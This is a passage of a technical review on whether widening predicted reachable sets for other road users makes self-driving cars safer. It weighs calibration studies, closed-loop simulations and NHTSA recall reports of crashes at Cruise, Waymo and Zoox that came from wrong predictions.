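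Chakraborty and colleagues rank the methods by balanced error rate, the average of the share of unsafe plans missed and the share of safe plans flagged. This treats missing 1 per cent of unsafe plans as no worse than flagging 1 per cent of safe ones. Plain FORCE-OPT had the lowest rate in Singapore, at 5.8 per cent, and the version with the predicted-bounds fallback had the lowest in Boston, at 6.8 per cent.

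### How many unsafe plans there were

The paper doesn't give the number of unsafe plans, but its percentages suggest there were 54 in Boston and 33 in Singapore. The false negative rates for Boston all match whole numbers of missed plans out of 54 (0, 2, 4, 5, 7, 28 or 30), and those for Singapore match 0, 1, 11 or 12 out of 33. Larger totals would also fit, but a total of 108 in Boston would require every count of missed plans to be even, which is unlikely.

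If there were 54 unsafe plans in Boston, the true miss rates are very uncertain.

| Method | Plans missed in Boston, out of 54 | 95% confidence interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| FORCE-OPT | 7 | 5 to 25% |
| With confidence filter | 4 | 2 to 18% |
| With predicted-bounds fallback | 2 | 0.5 to 13% |
| With worst-case fallback | 0 | 0 to 7% |

These intervals assume that the plans are independent. If several came from the same few drives, the uncertainty is greater still.

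The filter only enlarges FORCE-OPT's sets, so it catches every unsafe plan that FORCE-OPT catches. It also caught three more, or 5.6 per cent of the unsafe plans, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 per cent. All the methods were tested on the same plans, so the filter can have improved on FORCE-OPT even though the intervals overlap. Other ways of enlarging the sets might have caught the same three plans.

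The ranking in Singapore is even more fragile because FORCE-OPT missed only one plan there. A second miss would have raised its balanced error rate to 7.3 per cent and put it behind the version with the predicted-bounds fallback.

The difference between the cities could also be due to chance. FORCE-OPT missed eight plans, one in Singapore and seven in Boston. If its true miss rate were the same in both cities, a split at least this lopsided towards Boston would happen about 12 per cent of the time.

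### How large the shift was

FORCE-OPT's coverage was almost the same in both cities, and the uncalibrated ellipses covered more of the true paths in Boston than in Singapore. So on average, the predictor's uncertainty estimates were no worse in the new city, even though cars there drive on the right.

The false positives may reflect a shift that average coverage doesn't show. The worst-case set uses no predictor, and it flagged slightly more safe plans in Boston than in Singapore. So did Lindemann and colleagues' discs, which don't shrink when the predictor is confident. Close encounters therefore seem to have been at least as common in Boston, yet FORCE-OPT's false positive rate was 40 per cent lower there. The predictor may have produced smaller ellipses around the vehicles that came near the car, which would also explain the extra misses. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report the set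 sizes, which would help settle the question.

Coverage is a poor guide to how many unsafe plans a method catches. In Boston, Nakamura and Bansal's method covered 89 per cent of true paths, about as many as FORCE-OPT, but missed 30 of the 54 unsafe plans, while FORCE-OPT missed seven. The coverage figure includes vehicles that never come near the car, whose paths may be easier to predict than those of vehicles that cross in front of it.

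Chakraborty and colleagues' version of Nakamura and Bansal's method was also at a disadvantage. It kept only the central 3 per cent of the predicted controls, compared with 7.5 per cent in the original, which made its control bounds about 2.5 times narrower. It also used Trajectron++ as its predictor, whereas FORCE-OPT used a different one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sets.

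### Whether a constant widening would do as well

The filter raised coverage by 4.0 percentage points in Singapore and 3.5 in Boston, and multiplied the false positive rate by about 1.8 in both. A filter that detects unfamiliar traffic should widen the sets more in Boston than in Singapore, but the predictor was about equally reliable in both cities, so the filter may have had little to detect.

The fallbacks show the same pattern. The false positive rate with the worst-case fallback lies between that of FORCE-OPT and that of a permanent worst-case set. If the fallback took over equally often in easy and hard scenes, its position between the two implies that it was active about 45 per cent of the time in Singapore and 40 per cent in Boston. This rough estimate suggests that the fallback took over at least as often in the predictor's home city, Singapore, as in Boston.

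Part of the widening has nothing to do with surprising behaviour, because the filter gives every newly detected vehicle a wider set at first.

The test lacks a comparison with a version of FORCE-OPT that multiplies every covariance by the same constant. Researchers could choose the constant so that the false positive rate in Boston matches the filter's 9.16 per cent, then count the unsafe plans this version misses. If it also missed four, the filter would have had no benefit over uniform widening in this test. If it missed six or seven, the filter would have been adding width where it was needed.

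The project's web page, *Evaluating Motion Plan Safety with Trajectory Predictors*, shows a scene in which standard FORCE-OPT fails to cover a vehicle's true path but the version with the filter covers it. Widening the sets by a constant amount could have produced the same result.

This comparison matters more because the sets fell short of their target coverage in Singapore, reaching 90 per cent instead of 95. The filter raised coverage to about 94 per cent, so some of its gain may come from correcting sets that were too small to begin with. Better calibration would have fixed that problem in every scene.

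The separate factor for each prediction step and the similarity between neighbouring frames are two possible reasons for the shortfall. Lindemann and colleagues' discs had the same 95 per cent target and also fell short, reaching 89.5 per cent in Singapore. The cause therefore probably lies in the calibration data or in how the researchers counted coverage, rather than in FORCE-OPT's ellipses. The paper gives the size of the calibration set but not its source. If the set included scenes the predictor had trained on, the measured errors would have been too small, and so would the factors.

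Reporting coverage separately for each prediction step would show how much of the shortfall comes from the separate factors.

### A filter that made the sets narrower

Wang and colleagues trained and tested their acceleration predictor on drone recordings of German highways, where a confidence filter improved the predictions by narrowing them. The filter chose among five multipliers for the predicted standard deviations, from 1/3 to 3. They measured how much of the predicted probability fell on the grid cells around the vehicle's true position, using 100 random trajectories for each type of driving.

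| Prediction two seconds ahead | Keeping lane | Changing lane |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based model, no learned predictor | 43.1% | 26.8% |
| Learned predictor, no filter | 45.4% | 30.5% |
| Filter with three multipliers | 48.6% | 34.9% |
| Filter with five multipliers | 52.8% | 38.6% |

In the examples shown, the filter always converged to its smallest multiplier. With five multipliers available, this meant dividing the standard deviations by three. In one lane change, convergence took about four seconds.

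The predictor evidently spread its probability too widely. Its average position error after two seconds was only 0.34 metres, but without the filter, more than half of the probability lay outside a cross of grid cells 6 metres long and 3 metres wide around the vehicle.

The training method may explain the excess. Wang and colleagues used only the latest time step to convert uncertainty about acceleration into uncertainty about position. With steps of 0.4 seconds, a standard deviation of σ in acceleration gives only 0.08σ in position, so the network has to output an acceleration uncertainty of almost 4 m/s² to express a position uncertainty of 0.3 metres. The reachability calculation then applies that uncertainty at every step, which spreads the positions much too far. Dividing all the standard deviations by three from the start might have worked as well as the filter, so this study also needs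 a comparison with a constant divisor.

The narrower predictions helped in simulated cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moved into the car's lane. In one that ended in a crash, 2.6 seconds before impact, the estimated probability of a collision was about 20 per cent with the five-multiplier filter and 10 per cent without it. In a near miss, the estimate peaked at 3 per cent with the filter and 16 per cent without it. The alarm threshold was 5 per cent, so only the version without the filter raised a false alarm. Across 21 simulated crashes, the filter gave earlier warnings at every threshold the researchers tried.

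These experiments do not test a filter under distribution shift. The predictor was trained and run on the same set of highway recordings, which contain no dangerous events, so Wang and colleagues could not measure false negatives in real driving. The simulated vehicles followed standard car-following models and made smooth lane changes lasting 7.5 seconds. A filter that learns to rely on its predictor in such traffic may still react too slowly to a sudden swerve.

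### Stronger shifts

A better test needs a shift that clearly harms the predictor. Navarro and colleagues provide three such shifts, and one of their four main models is AutoBot, the type of predictor that FORCE-OPT uses. The table shows how much AutoBot's errors grew on held-out scenes relative to familiar ones. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which none of AutoBot's six forecasts came close enough to the true path. The collision rate is the share in which a forecast ran into another road user's actual path.

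| Held-out scenes | End-position error | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.7% | +1.9% | −7.3% |
| Many irrelevant road users, removed for the test | +27.4% | +34.4% | +12.4% |
| Most dangerous to the car | +21.2% | +4.4% | +44.7% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | +36.6% | +10.7% | −2.1% |

The irrelevant road users were those that human annotators had judged to have no influence on the car. Removing them raised AutoBot's miss rate by a third, though it should not affect a good forecast.

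AutoBot's accuracy fell more under the shifts than that of the other three main models, but AutoBot still had the lowest collision rate of all the models in every test. A large relative decline in accuracy therefore doesn't make a predictor the worst choice.

Navarro and colleagues measured errors in individual forecasts, not the coverage of reachable sets, but a rough calculation shows how larger errors could reduce coverage. Suppose a set covers 95 per cent of positions and the errors follow a two-dimensional normal distribution. If every error grows by 37 per cent, as AutoBot's average error did on unfamiliar layouts, coverage falls to about 80 per cent and misses quadruple. However, FORCE-OPT's coverage did not fall in Boston.

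The confidence filter might barely respond to such a change. It lowers confidence in the predictor only when D², the squared error measured in calibrated standard deviations, exceeds about 3.4. Errors 37 per cent larger raise the average D² from 2 to 3.7, just above that threshold. Errors 21 or 27 per cent larger raise it only to 2.9 or 3.2, so an observation with the average D² would still increase confidence in the predictor.

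This assumes that the short-term errors the filter measures grow as much as the errors at the end of the forecast. If they do, a constant extra margin would suit a predictor that has become slightly worse everywhere, and the filter would help more with the occasional driver who departs far from the forecast.

Researchers could run a much larger version of the Boston test on the scenes from Navarro and colleagues, who held out more than 6,000 for each shift (15 per cent of about 45,000). They could calibrate the sets on familiar scenes and create unsafe plans in the held-out ones. They could then adjust the filter, the fallbacks and a constant widening to the same false positive rate and compare how many unsafe plans each one misses.

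Such a comparison would need far more than 54 unsafe plans. Suppose the filter and the constant widening disagree on 5 per cent of the plans, and their true miss rates differ by 2 percentage points. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent probability would take about 1,000 independent plans.

### What recorded driving leaves out

In the FORCE-OPT test, only the self-driving car's plan is dangerous. The other vehicle does what it did in a recording that ended safely, so the test includes few, if any, of the drivers who worry engineers most, such as one who runs a red light across the car's path. The 54 plans therefore show how well the sets cover ordinary drivers in Boston, but the case for widening the sets depends mostly on unusual drivers.

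In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) say this problem arises because ordinary driving logs, including nuScenes, contain only safe driving. Three of the researchers also worked on FORCE-OPT. They say reachability methods that assume less than the worst case have not been well studied under distribution shift.

Patrikar and colleagues propose using written reports of real crashes as a remedy. They used an AI model that processes images and text to classify possible driving actions, and compared its answers with human labels on 1,275 examples. When the model could look up similar scenes only from safe recordings, it correctly identified 68 per cent of unsafe actions and 27 per cent of those that a reasonable driver would choose. Adding crash reports lowered the figure for unsafe actions to 50 per cent and raised the figure for reasonable ones to 53 per cent.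 Patrikar and colleagues attribute many of the missed dangers to the small number of crash reports, because the model seemed to treat the lack of a similar crash as a sign of safety.

Researchers could also turn crash reports into simulated scenes to supply the unusual drivers missing from tests of reachable sets. But Patrikar and colleagues say it is unclear whether such simulations are realistic enough to support a claim about safety.

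The error rates depend on "safe" and "unsafe" labels that are themselves uncertain. Some plans labeled unsafe might not have ended in a crash, because a real driver could have seen the re-timed car coming and braked. A recorded drive is labeled safe even if it passed very close to another vehicle, so a sensible warning about it counts as a false positive.

The scores also leave out timing. Chakraborty and colleagues score each recorded moment separately, so an alarm two seconds before a collision counts the same as an alarm half a second before, although the difference can decide whether the car stops in time. A missed danger also counts as an error even if the car catches it half a second later, while it can still brake.

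## Do widened sets prevent collisions when the car acts on them?

A closed-loop test lets the car brake or steer when its plan enters a reachable set, so it shows whether the warning came early enough. In several simulated tests, a car that relied on its predictor crashed when another road user did something unexpected, while a car with wider sets avoided the crash. This evidence is thin because researchers picked or scripted nearly all of the unexpected behaviour, and most runs lasted about ten seconds or less. In the one test on randomly sampled traffic, the only crash happened because a set was too large.

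### Two seconds of extra warning

Nakamura and Bansal tried their confidence filter on two nuScenes scenes, the U-turn from the rightmost lane and the driver who ignores a stop sign. A simulated car approaches the junction at 21 m/s (76 km/h). If the other car's tube touches the simulated car's path over the next three seconds, the simulated car brakes just hard enough to stop at the line. If it can no longer stop there, it brakes at 10 m/s², about the limit for tyres on a dry road.

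| Scene | Filter | Distance to the stop line at the first alarm | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-turn | on | 52.5 m | 4.2 m/s² | stops at the line |
| U-turn | off | 10.5 m | 10 m/s² | collision |
| Stop sign | on | 47.8 m | 4.6 m/s² | stops at the line |
| Stop sign | off | 5.8 m | 10 m/s² | collision |

One figure caption in the paper gives 37.3 metres for the stop sign, but the stated braking fits 47.8.

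Without the filter, the car needed 22 metres to stop and had less than half that distance. The filter raised the alarm 42 metres earlier in both scenes, which is two seconds, or four of the dataset's half-second steps. One extra second of warning would have been enough for a hard stop. With it, the car would have had 31.5 metres in the U-turn and 26.8 metres at the stop sign, and could have stopped at the line by braking at 7.0 and 8.2 m/s² respectively.

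The three-second horizon may have determined when the early alarm came. One step before the alarm in the U-turn scene, the car was travelling at 21 m/s and was 63 metres from the line, so its three-second plan ended at the line. The alarm came at the first step where the plan entered the junction, and a permanently wide set could hardly have raised it sooner. Nakamura and Bansal compare the filter only with the unwidened predictor, so their results show that a wider set would have prevented both crashes, but not whether it helps to widen the set only after a surprise.

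A third scene with a driver who behaves normally would have shown whether their hand-tuned minimum confidence makes the car brake for nothing.

### Prediction alone, caution alone, and a mixture

Contreras and colleagues compare their method with a set that is always wide. Each planner drove 20 simulated runs of 6.3 seconds on a two-lane road, starting at 10 m/s about 40 metres from a pedestrian. The pedestrian crossed as in a recording in ten runs, and in the other ten turned after 1.3 seconds and ran at the car.

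A car that used only the ten networks' forecast got past the pedestrian in seven of the ten ordinary runs, but it collided when the pedestrian turned hostile. A car that always avoided the worst-case disc had no collisions but never reached its goal. OOD-MPC, which switches between the two, had no collisions and got past the pedestrian in six ordinary runs. The conformal planner by Lindemann and colleagues also got past in six, but it collided in the hostile case because it had calibrated its discs on prediction errors for ordinary pedestrians.

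So switching led to one fewer success in ten than prediction alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Getting past the pedestrian is also an odd measure of success at a crossing, because a car that stops and lets the person finish, as the law in many countries requires, counts as a failure. At 1.1 m/s, about the average speed in the training data, a pedestrian takes 6.5 seconds to cross the 7.2-metre road, slightly longer than the run lasts.

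The detector's false alarm rate of 4.4 per cent amounts to more than one false alarm per ordinary crossing. Contreras and colleagues do not report how hard the car braked in response to these alarms.

The hostile runs were also easier because the road was otherwise empty. If the car held its speed, it was about 27 metres from the crossing when the pedestrian turned, and it travelled another 6 metres before the detector reacted. The pedestrian could cover 22 metres before the run ended, so a car that only stopped would still have been hit. To avoid contact, the car had to steer around the pedestrian or back away. The simulated car can reverse, and nothing was behind it.

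Yang and colleagues make a similar comparison on a highway, using their contingency planner with learned control bounds. In the recorded scene, a car changes lane, pauses, then abruptly moves over again just as the self-driving car arrives. The table includes peak sideways jerk, the fastest change in sideways acceleration, as a measure of discomfort.

| Planner | Collisions | Closest distance to another vehicle | Average speed | Peak sideways jerk |
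|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-speed forecasts on both paths | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
| Older planner with constant-speed forecasts | 18% | 0.35 m | 20.2 m/s | 3.8 m/s³ |
| Fixed bounds of 3 m/s², with a backup path | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
| Learned bounds, no separate backup path | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |
| Learned bounds, with a backup path | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |

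With fixed bounds, the car covered 186 metres in about 12 seconds, compared with 228 metres for the full method. The fixed bounds kept the car cautious throughout, which delayed it by a little over two seconds in one cut-in and made the ride rougher. Learning the bounds avoided nearly all of that delay.

The full method also passed closer to the other vehicle, at 1.5 metres instead of 6.5, and part of its speed comes from that smaller margin. That distance was safe against a recording, but a real driver might have drifted further across.

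In a simulated junction without traffic lights, an oncoming car suddenly turned across the self-driving car's path. Both planners that relied on constant-speed forecasts collided. The planner with fixed bounds waited until the whole junction was clear, while the full method got through with 0.55 metres to spare. Yang and colleagues also drove two 1:10-scale cars, one modified to move erratically. The other car overtook it at about 3 m/s without a collision, both when the erratic car cut in abruptly and when it drifted over steadily.

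### How much of the cost comes from the planner

Much of the slowdown from caution depends on the planner, as the two planners with learned bounds in the highway table show. A backup path lets the car drive faster, but only if it can split from the main path early. When Yang and colleagues lengthened the shared part of the paths from 0.4 seconds to 1.6 seconds or more at the junction, the car slowed down until the other driver's intention was clear.

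*DualShield* gives a similar result for backward sets. Yang and colleagues simulated 100 quarter-scale U-turns in front of two oncoming vehicles. The oncoming drivers randomly yielded, ignored the car, or accelerated to contest the right of way. The planner forecasts that they will hold their speed, but a stored backward set guides its choice of path and corrects the controls it sends to the car.

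DualShield completed every U-turn without a collision, in 4.7 seconds on average. A planner that only penalised closeness to other vehicles took 4.3 seconds and collided in 10 per cent of runs. Another planner used the same stored set as DualShield, but as a filter on random variations of its current path. It also avoided every collision, but it completed only 80 per cent of the turns and took 7.4 seconds. A standard optimising planner had no collisions either, because it never completed the turn, so collision rate alone does not distinguish it from DualShield.

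In these tests, drivers depart from the constant-speed forecast but stay within the set's assumptions. The set allows the other drivers to accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and the aggressive drivers accelerate at exactly that limit. The result shows that a set with correct bounds can make up for a poor forecast. The tests don't cover drivers who exceed the bounds, which is the danger when traffic differs from the data used to choose the bounds.

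DualShield is also currently too slow for the road. It took 0.78 seconds to compute each step, but each step covers only 0.1 seconds of driving. Yang and colleagues expect parallel computing to reduce the computation time.

### Replanning does part of the work

A car that replans several times a second can recover from some bad forecasts without a wider set. To separate the effect of replanning from that of widening the set, Rahaman and colleagues tested each planner both following its first plan to the end and replanning at every step. In their simulated corridor, one obstacle comes towards the car in its own lane and another moves in the next lane.

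The baseline was again the planner by Lindemann and colleagues, calibrated once on unshifted data. When the obstacles' destinations moved sideways and the car could not replan, the car often violated the safety distance. With replanning, violations were rarer, even where the discs no longer reached their target coverage. The two versions with a robust margin stayed almost perfectly safe with or without replanning.

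The extra margin therefore helped least in the mode a real car would use. The shift was mild, however. The obstacles' range of speeds barely changed, and their sideways movement built up gradually, which gave a replanning car time to respond. Lindemann and colleagues' planner was not safe against the pedestrian who ran at the car.

Rahaman and colleagues say their robust planner is not overly conservative, but they support this with pictures of example runs instead of travel times.

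### What caution costs in ordinary traffic

Only Muthali and colleagues tested their sets on traffic not selected for its difficulty. They took 200 random scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and used the first seven seconds of each to calibrate. The simulated car then drove for three seconds towards the place the recorded driver had reached, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. Progress is the share of the distance to that place that the car closed.

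| Method | Progress | Collisions | Average set size at 0.5 s | Average set size at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muthali and colleagues | 54% | 0 of 200 | 61 m² | 3,885 m² |
| Nakamura and Bansal | 49% | 0 of 200 | 64 m² | 5,892 m² |
| Luo and colleagues | 31% | 1 of 200 | 448 m² | 2,687 m² |

Even the best method got the car only about half as far as the human driver in those three seconds, leaving it about 14 metres short if the human covered 30. On average, the car stayed about 1.5 times as far from the nearest vehicle as the human did. Muthali and colleagues did not run their planner without reachable sets, so some of the lost progress may be due to the planner itself.

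The car's progress depended more on the size of the sets at short horizons than at long ones. The method by Luo and colleagues, which builds calibrated sets without a motion model, had the smallest sets at three seconds. The car still made the least progress with it, because its sets at half a second were seven times as large as those of the other methods. A large set three seconds ahead leaves the car time to drive on and check again, but a large set half a second ahead forces it to react at once.

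That method also had the only collision, which happened when one of its sets was so large that the planner made a sharp evasive manoeuvre. Widening a set cannot raise the false negative rate of a plan check, but it can raise the number of crashes, because the car has to do something when the check fails.

The absence of other collisions is weak evidence that the sets prevented any. The recorded drivers got through all 200 scenes without such sets, and a car using only a point forecast might have done so too. Nakamura and Bansal's method also had no collisions, even though its coverage fell, on average, slightly short of the 95 per cent target at two of the six prediction steps.

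Contreras and colleagues included the method of Muthali and colleagues in their comparison, where it did less well. The car never hit the pedestrian, even in the hostile runs, but it was about as cautious as with the worst-case disc and failed to get past. Progress on streets full of cars may therefore be a poor guide to how a method handles pedestrians.

Muthali and colleagues also describe an experiment with Boeing vehicles, though not with a self-driving car. Their software drew a reachable set for a ground vehicle near a runway and warned a landing aircraft if the set touched the runway. They present it as a demonstration and do not count missed or false warnings.

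### Few scenes and many repeats

The studies differ in how they created the unexpected behaviour and in what they measured as its cost.

| Study | Source of the unexpected behaviour | Runs per method | Do others react to the car? | Cost of caution reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and Bansal | two scenes chosen from recordings | 2 | no | none |
| Contreras and colleagues | scripted attack by a pedestrian | 20 | only the attacker | runs that get past the pedestrian |
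| Rahaman and colleagues | destinations moved sideways | 10 shifted settings | left to future work | none |
| Yang and colleagues, highway | one recorded cut-in | 33 | no | speed, distance, jerk |
| Yang and colleagues, *DualShield* | scripted drivers | 100 | only those who yield | time, completed turns, jerk |
| Muthali and colleagues | none, random scenes | 200 | no | progress, distance to others |

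In the first five tests, the people who designed the method also designed or chose the shift. They knew what kind of shift their method should detect, and in most cases they used that kind. Rahaman and colleagues, for example, moved the obstacles sideways and let their system measure sideways speed. None of these tests used a shift chosen by someone who did not know how the method worked.

Both tests also seem to have fewer independent results than runs. In the highway test, Yang and colleagues used 11 starting gaps with three runs each. The collision rates, 27.27 and 18.18 per cent, are 3/11 and 2/11, so the three runs at each gap probably had the same outcome. In the *DualShield* test, every success and collision rate is a multiple of ten per cent, which is consistent with ten set-ups that each had the same outcome in all ten runs.

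If so, the evidence amounts to about 11 independent highway cases and ten independent U-turns. Zero collisions in 33 independent highway runs would rule out a true collision rate above about 9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With 11 runs, that limit rises to 24 per cent. For the U-turns, the limit rises from 3 per cent with 100 independent runs to 26 per cent with ten.

Muthali and colleagues' 200 scenes are more varied, but at three seconds each they total only ten minutes of driving. Going that long without a crash would be unremarkable for a driver, though even one crash would be a terrible record.

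### Other drivers would respond to the caution

Recorded vehicles keep to their paths whatever the self-driving car does. This can make caution look more dangerous than it is, because a recorded vehicle behind the car will not slow down when the car brakes. It can also hide some of the delay that caution causes. If the car hesitates at a junction, one real driver after another may take the gap, but in a recording the gap stays open.

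Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who decides whether to cross by watching how the car accelerates. If the car widens its sets and slows down, more people may step out in front of it. In their simulation, though, the pedestrian moves away from the car, which makes the encounter safer.

The yielding drivers in *DualShield* react by keeping a safe distance behind the car, which also helps prevent collisions. A driver who only sometimes yields would be a harder test. Tian and colleagues simulated drivers who respond to the car's choices, but they generated those responses with the same kind of game that the car used to predict them.

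### Braking for a false alarm

None of these studies reports how often the car braked hard because of a false alarm, or how often that braking led to a rear-end collision. Nakamura and Bansal report the braking for two alarms, both of which were correct. Contreras and colleagues count false alarms but not the braking that followed. Yang and colleagues report jerk for their two planners, but jerk measures comfort over a whole run and doesn't separate necessary from unnecessary braking. Tian and colleagues come closest. They counted how often the safety controller overrode the planner for drivers who behaved as predicted, but an override can be a slight change in steering.

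The risk of being hit from behind depends on how hard the self-driving car brakes. Suppose another vehicle follows it at 21 m/s, and that vehicle's driver takes one second to respond. If the self-driving car brakes at 4.2 m/s², as it did with the filter in the U-turn scene, a follower who brakes equally hard needs a gap of 21 metres. If it brakes at 10 m/s² and the follower manages only 6 m/s², the RSS formula gives a gap of 36 metres, or 1.7 seconds at that speed, which is more than many drivers leave.

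When the danger is real, an early warning also protects the vehicle behind, because the car can brake firmly instead of making an emergency stop. But a false alarm makes the car brake just as firmly for no reason, which creates a new risk. Which effect is larger depends on the ratio of false alarms to real ones, and tests made up mostly of dangerous encounters cannot measure that ratio.

Muthali and colleagues' scenes contain some indirect evidence. Their car made much less progress than the recorded driver, and the vehicles around it did not react, so a vehicle close behind could have run into it. Yet the two methods with small early sets had no collisions. The planner avoids the sets of the three nearest vehicles, which can include one behind, and this may have kept the car from braking too sharply. Muthali and colleagues do not report how many of the 200 scenes had a vehicle following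 closely.

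## Would wider sets have helped in prediction failures on public roads?

When a company recalls self-driving software in the United States, it files a public account of the fault with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. In several of these accounts, the company attributes a crash to a wrong prediction of another vehicle's motion. The accounts describe roughly what the software predicted and what happened, but they omit the exact forecasts, measured states and distances that a reachability calculation needs. Any conclusion about how a wider set would have performed is therefore an inference.

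### A bus with its front section out of view

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Cruise hit the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and its rear section blocked the car's view of its front section. Cruise explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that the software assumed the hidden front section was still moving forward and the rear would follow it. The bus was actually slowing down. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, causing minor damage and no injuries.

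The fault came from a software release ten weeks earlier, not from a change in traffic. Cruise's cars met articulated buses every day, and the company called this bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable. Cruise updated all 300 vehicles within two days and said the error would not recur, but it described the update only as improving performance near articulated vehicles.

A slightly earlier warning could have prevented this crash. If the bus was stationary at impact and the car was braking at 4 m/s², the car needed another 2.5 metres to stop. At an initial speed of 10 m/s, braking a quarter of a second sooner would have given it that distance.

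A confidence filter might have gained that time if it had compared the forecast with the visible rear section of the bus. Suppose the bus braked at 2 m/s² while the software expected a steady speed. After half a second, the forecast would be wrong by 0.25 metres, too little to lower confidence if the standard deviation is 0.3 metres. If the software didn't correct its forecast, the error would reach 1 metre after a full second, which is enough to lower confidence. A filter that tracked the front section would have had no observations to compare with the forecast.

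A worst-case set drawn from the rear section's true position and speed would have accounted for the bus's braking. But suppose the software treated the bus as one vehicle and used the front section's estimated speed, 5 m/s, when the bus had already stopped. Even if the set allowed for braking at 4 m/s², it would begin 3.1 metres ahead of the real back of the bus. A car that planned to stop at the edge of that set, also braking at 4 m/s², would hit the bus at 5 m/s. Cruise's accounts don't make clear whether the software had the bus's current speed wrong or only its future motion.

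### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck in a centre turn lane was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the next lane. A car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

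In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed pickup's motion. Its *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo updated the 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January, but neither account explains what the update changed or which path the software had expected the pickup to take.

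The software may have expected the pickup to drive off along its long axis, as a car under its own power would. The table gives results for this case, with a pickup 5.5 metres long and 2 metres wide that is actually moving straight along the road at 10 m/s. The worst-case set comes from an ordinary car model that allows cornering at up to 8 m/s².

| Angle to the road | Forecast error after 0.5 s | Time for which the set misses the pickup | Largest gap between set and pickup's centre | Width of road the pickup takes up |
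|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.3 m | 0.7 s | 0.4 m | 3.4 m |
| 30° | 2.6 m | 1.3 s | 1.7 m | 4.5 m |
| 45° | 3.8 m | 2.0 s | 3.7 m | 5.3 m |

A confidence filter would probably have reacted in time. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, any error above about 0.55 metres in a half-second forecast lowers confidence. The pickup stayed at its angle, so every new forecast would have been wrong in the same way. The low relative speed suggests that the cars had time to collect several observations.

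Widening the forecast would still not have been enough. At 30 degrees, the three-second forecast is about 15 metres from the pickup's true position, much further than FORCE-OPT's filter can widen a set. The car would have needed a fallback that was not based on the forecast.

The worst-case set fails during the first second or so, when a nearby vehicle matters most. The model assumes that a vehicle moves in the direction its wheels roll, so a pickup angled 30 degrees to the road has to swing out before it can steer back. No acceleration or steering input in the model reproduces the motion of a vehicle that slides along at a fixed angle behind a truck. A collision radius of 1.5 metres would cover most of the 1.7-metre gap but leave no margin for the pickup's extra width.

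Koschi and Althoff's constant-velocity disc is cruder but does better here because it ignores which way a vehicle faces, so a pickup towed at a steady speed stays at the disc's centre. However, they intersect the disc with other sets, and if one of those rests on a wrong assumption, the result could again exclude the pickup. A self-driving car could use the disc alone for any vehicle whose heading differs from its direction of travel.

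All this assumes that the car measured the pickup's heading correctly, and neither of Waymo's accounts states otherwise. If the software had taken the pickup to be lined up with the road, the assumed outline would have been wrong. With the pickup at 30 degrees to the road, 1.2 metres of it would stick out on each side of that outline. Looser control bounds may hide such an error by enlarging the set, but they do not correct it, because the set would still be too small at the present moment, before any control has had time to act.

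In the extreme case, the software does not detect the road user and so computes no set. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported such a fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). At speeds below 0.5 m/s, its vehicles might not detect a person lying at certain points right beside them.

The second Phoenix collision also shows a limit of confidence filters. A filter estimates confidence separately for each pair of car and road user, so the second Waymo car's filter would have started at its normal confidence level for forecasts of the pickup, no matter how badly the first car's forecasts had just failed.

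### A driver who stopped to give way

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox gives the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025): when a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, a robotaxi travelling at more than 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other car stopped and yielded. Nobody was hurt. Zoox kept its driverless vehicles off Las Vegas roads with limits above 40 mph until it had updated the software about a week later, but it did not describe the change.

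Here the software was wrong about which part of the road would be free. A worst-case set would have covered both the lane ahead and the place where the other car stopped. A narrow set around the forecast would have covered only the lane ahead, so a plan to steer through the place where the car stopped could have passed the check.

With both routes blocked, the robotaxi would have had to brake. Stopping from 40 mph takes 40 metres when braking at 4 m/s² and 20 metres at 8 m/s². The filing gives no distances, so we can't tell whether the robotaxi had room to stop when the car began to creep out. Keeping enough room in every such encounter would mean slowing down for many drivers who are only edging forward to see.

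A filter on positions would probably have reacted too late. If the predictor expected the stopped car to pull away at 2 m/s², the position error after half a second would again be only 0.25 metres, while the robotaxi would have travelled another 9 metres. A filter on accelerations would have had a better chance of reacting in time.

A predictor with several modes might have included the stop among them. But the words "inaccurately confident" suggest that the software gave the stop little weight, and FORCE-OPT's optimisation drops low-weight modes.

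### An emergency brake that relied on a forecast

In an earlier crash, on 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another vehicle approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature similar to a fallback, called the reflexive planner, braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other vehicle then left its lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

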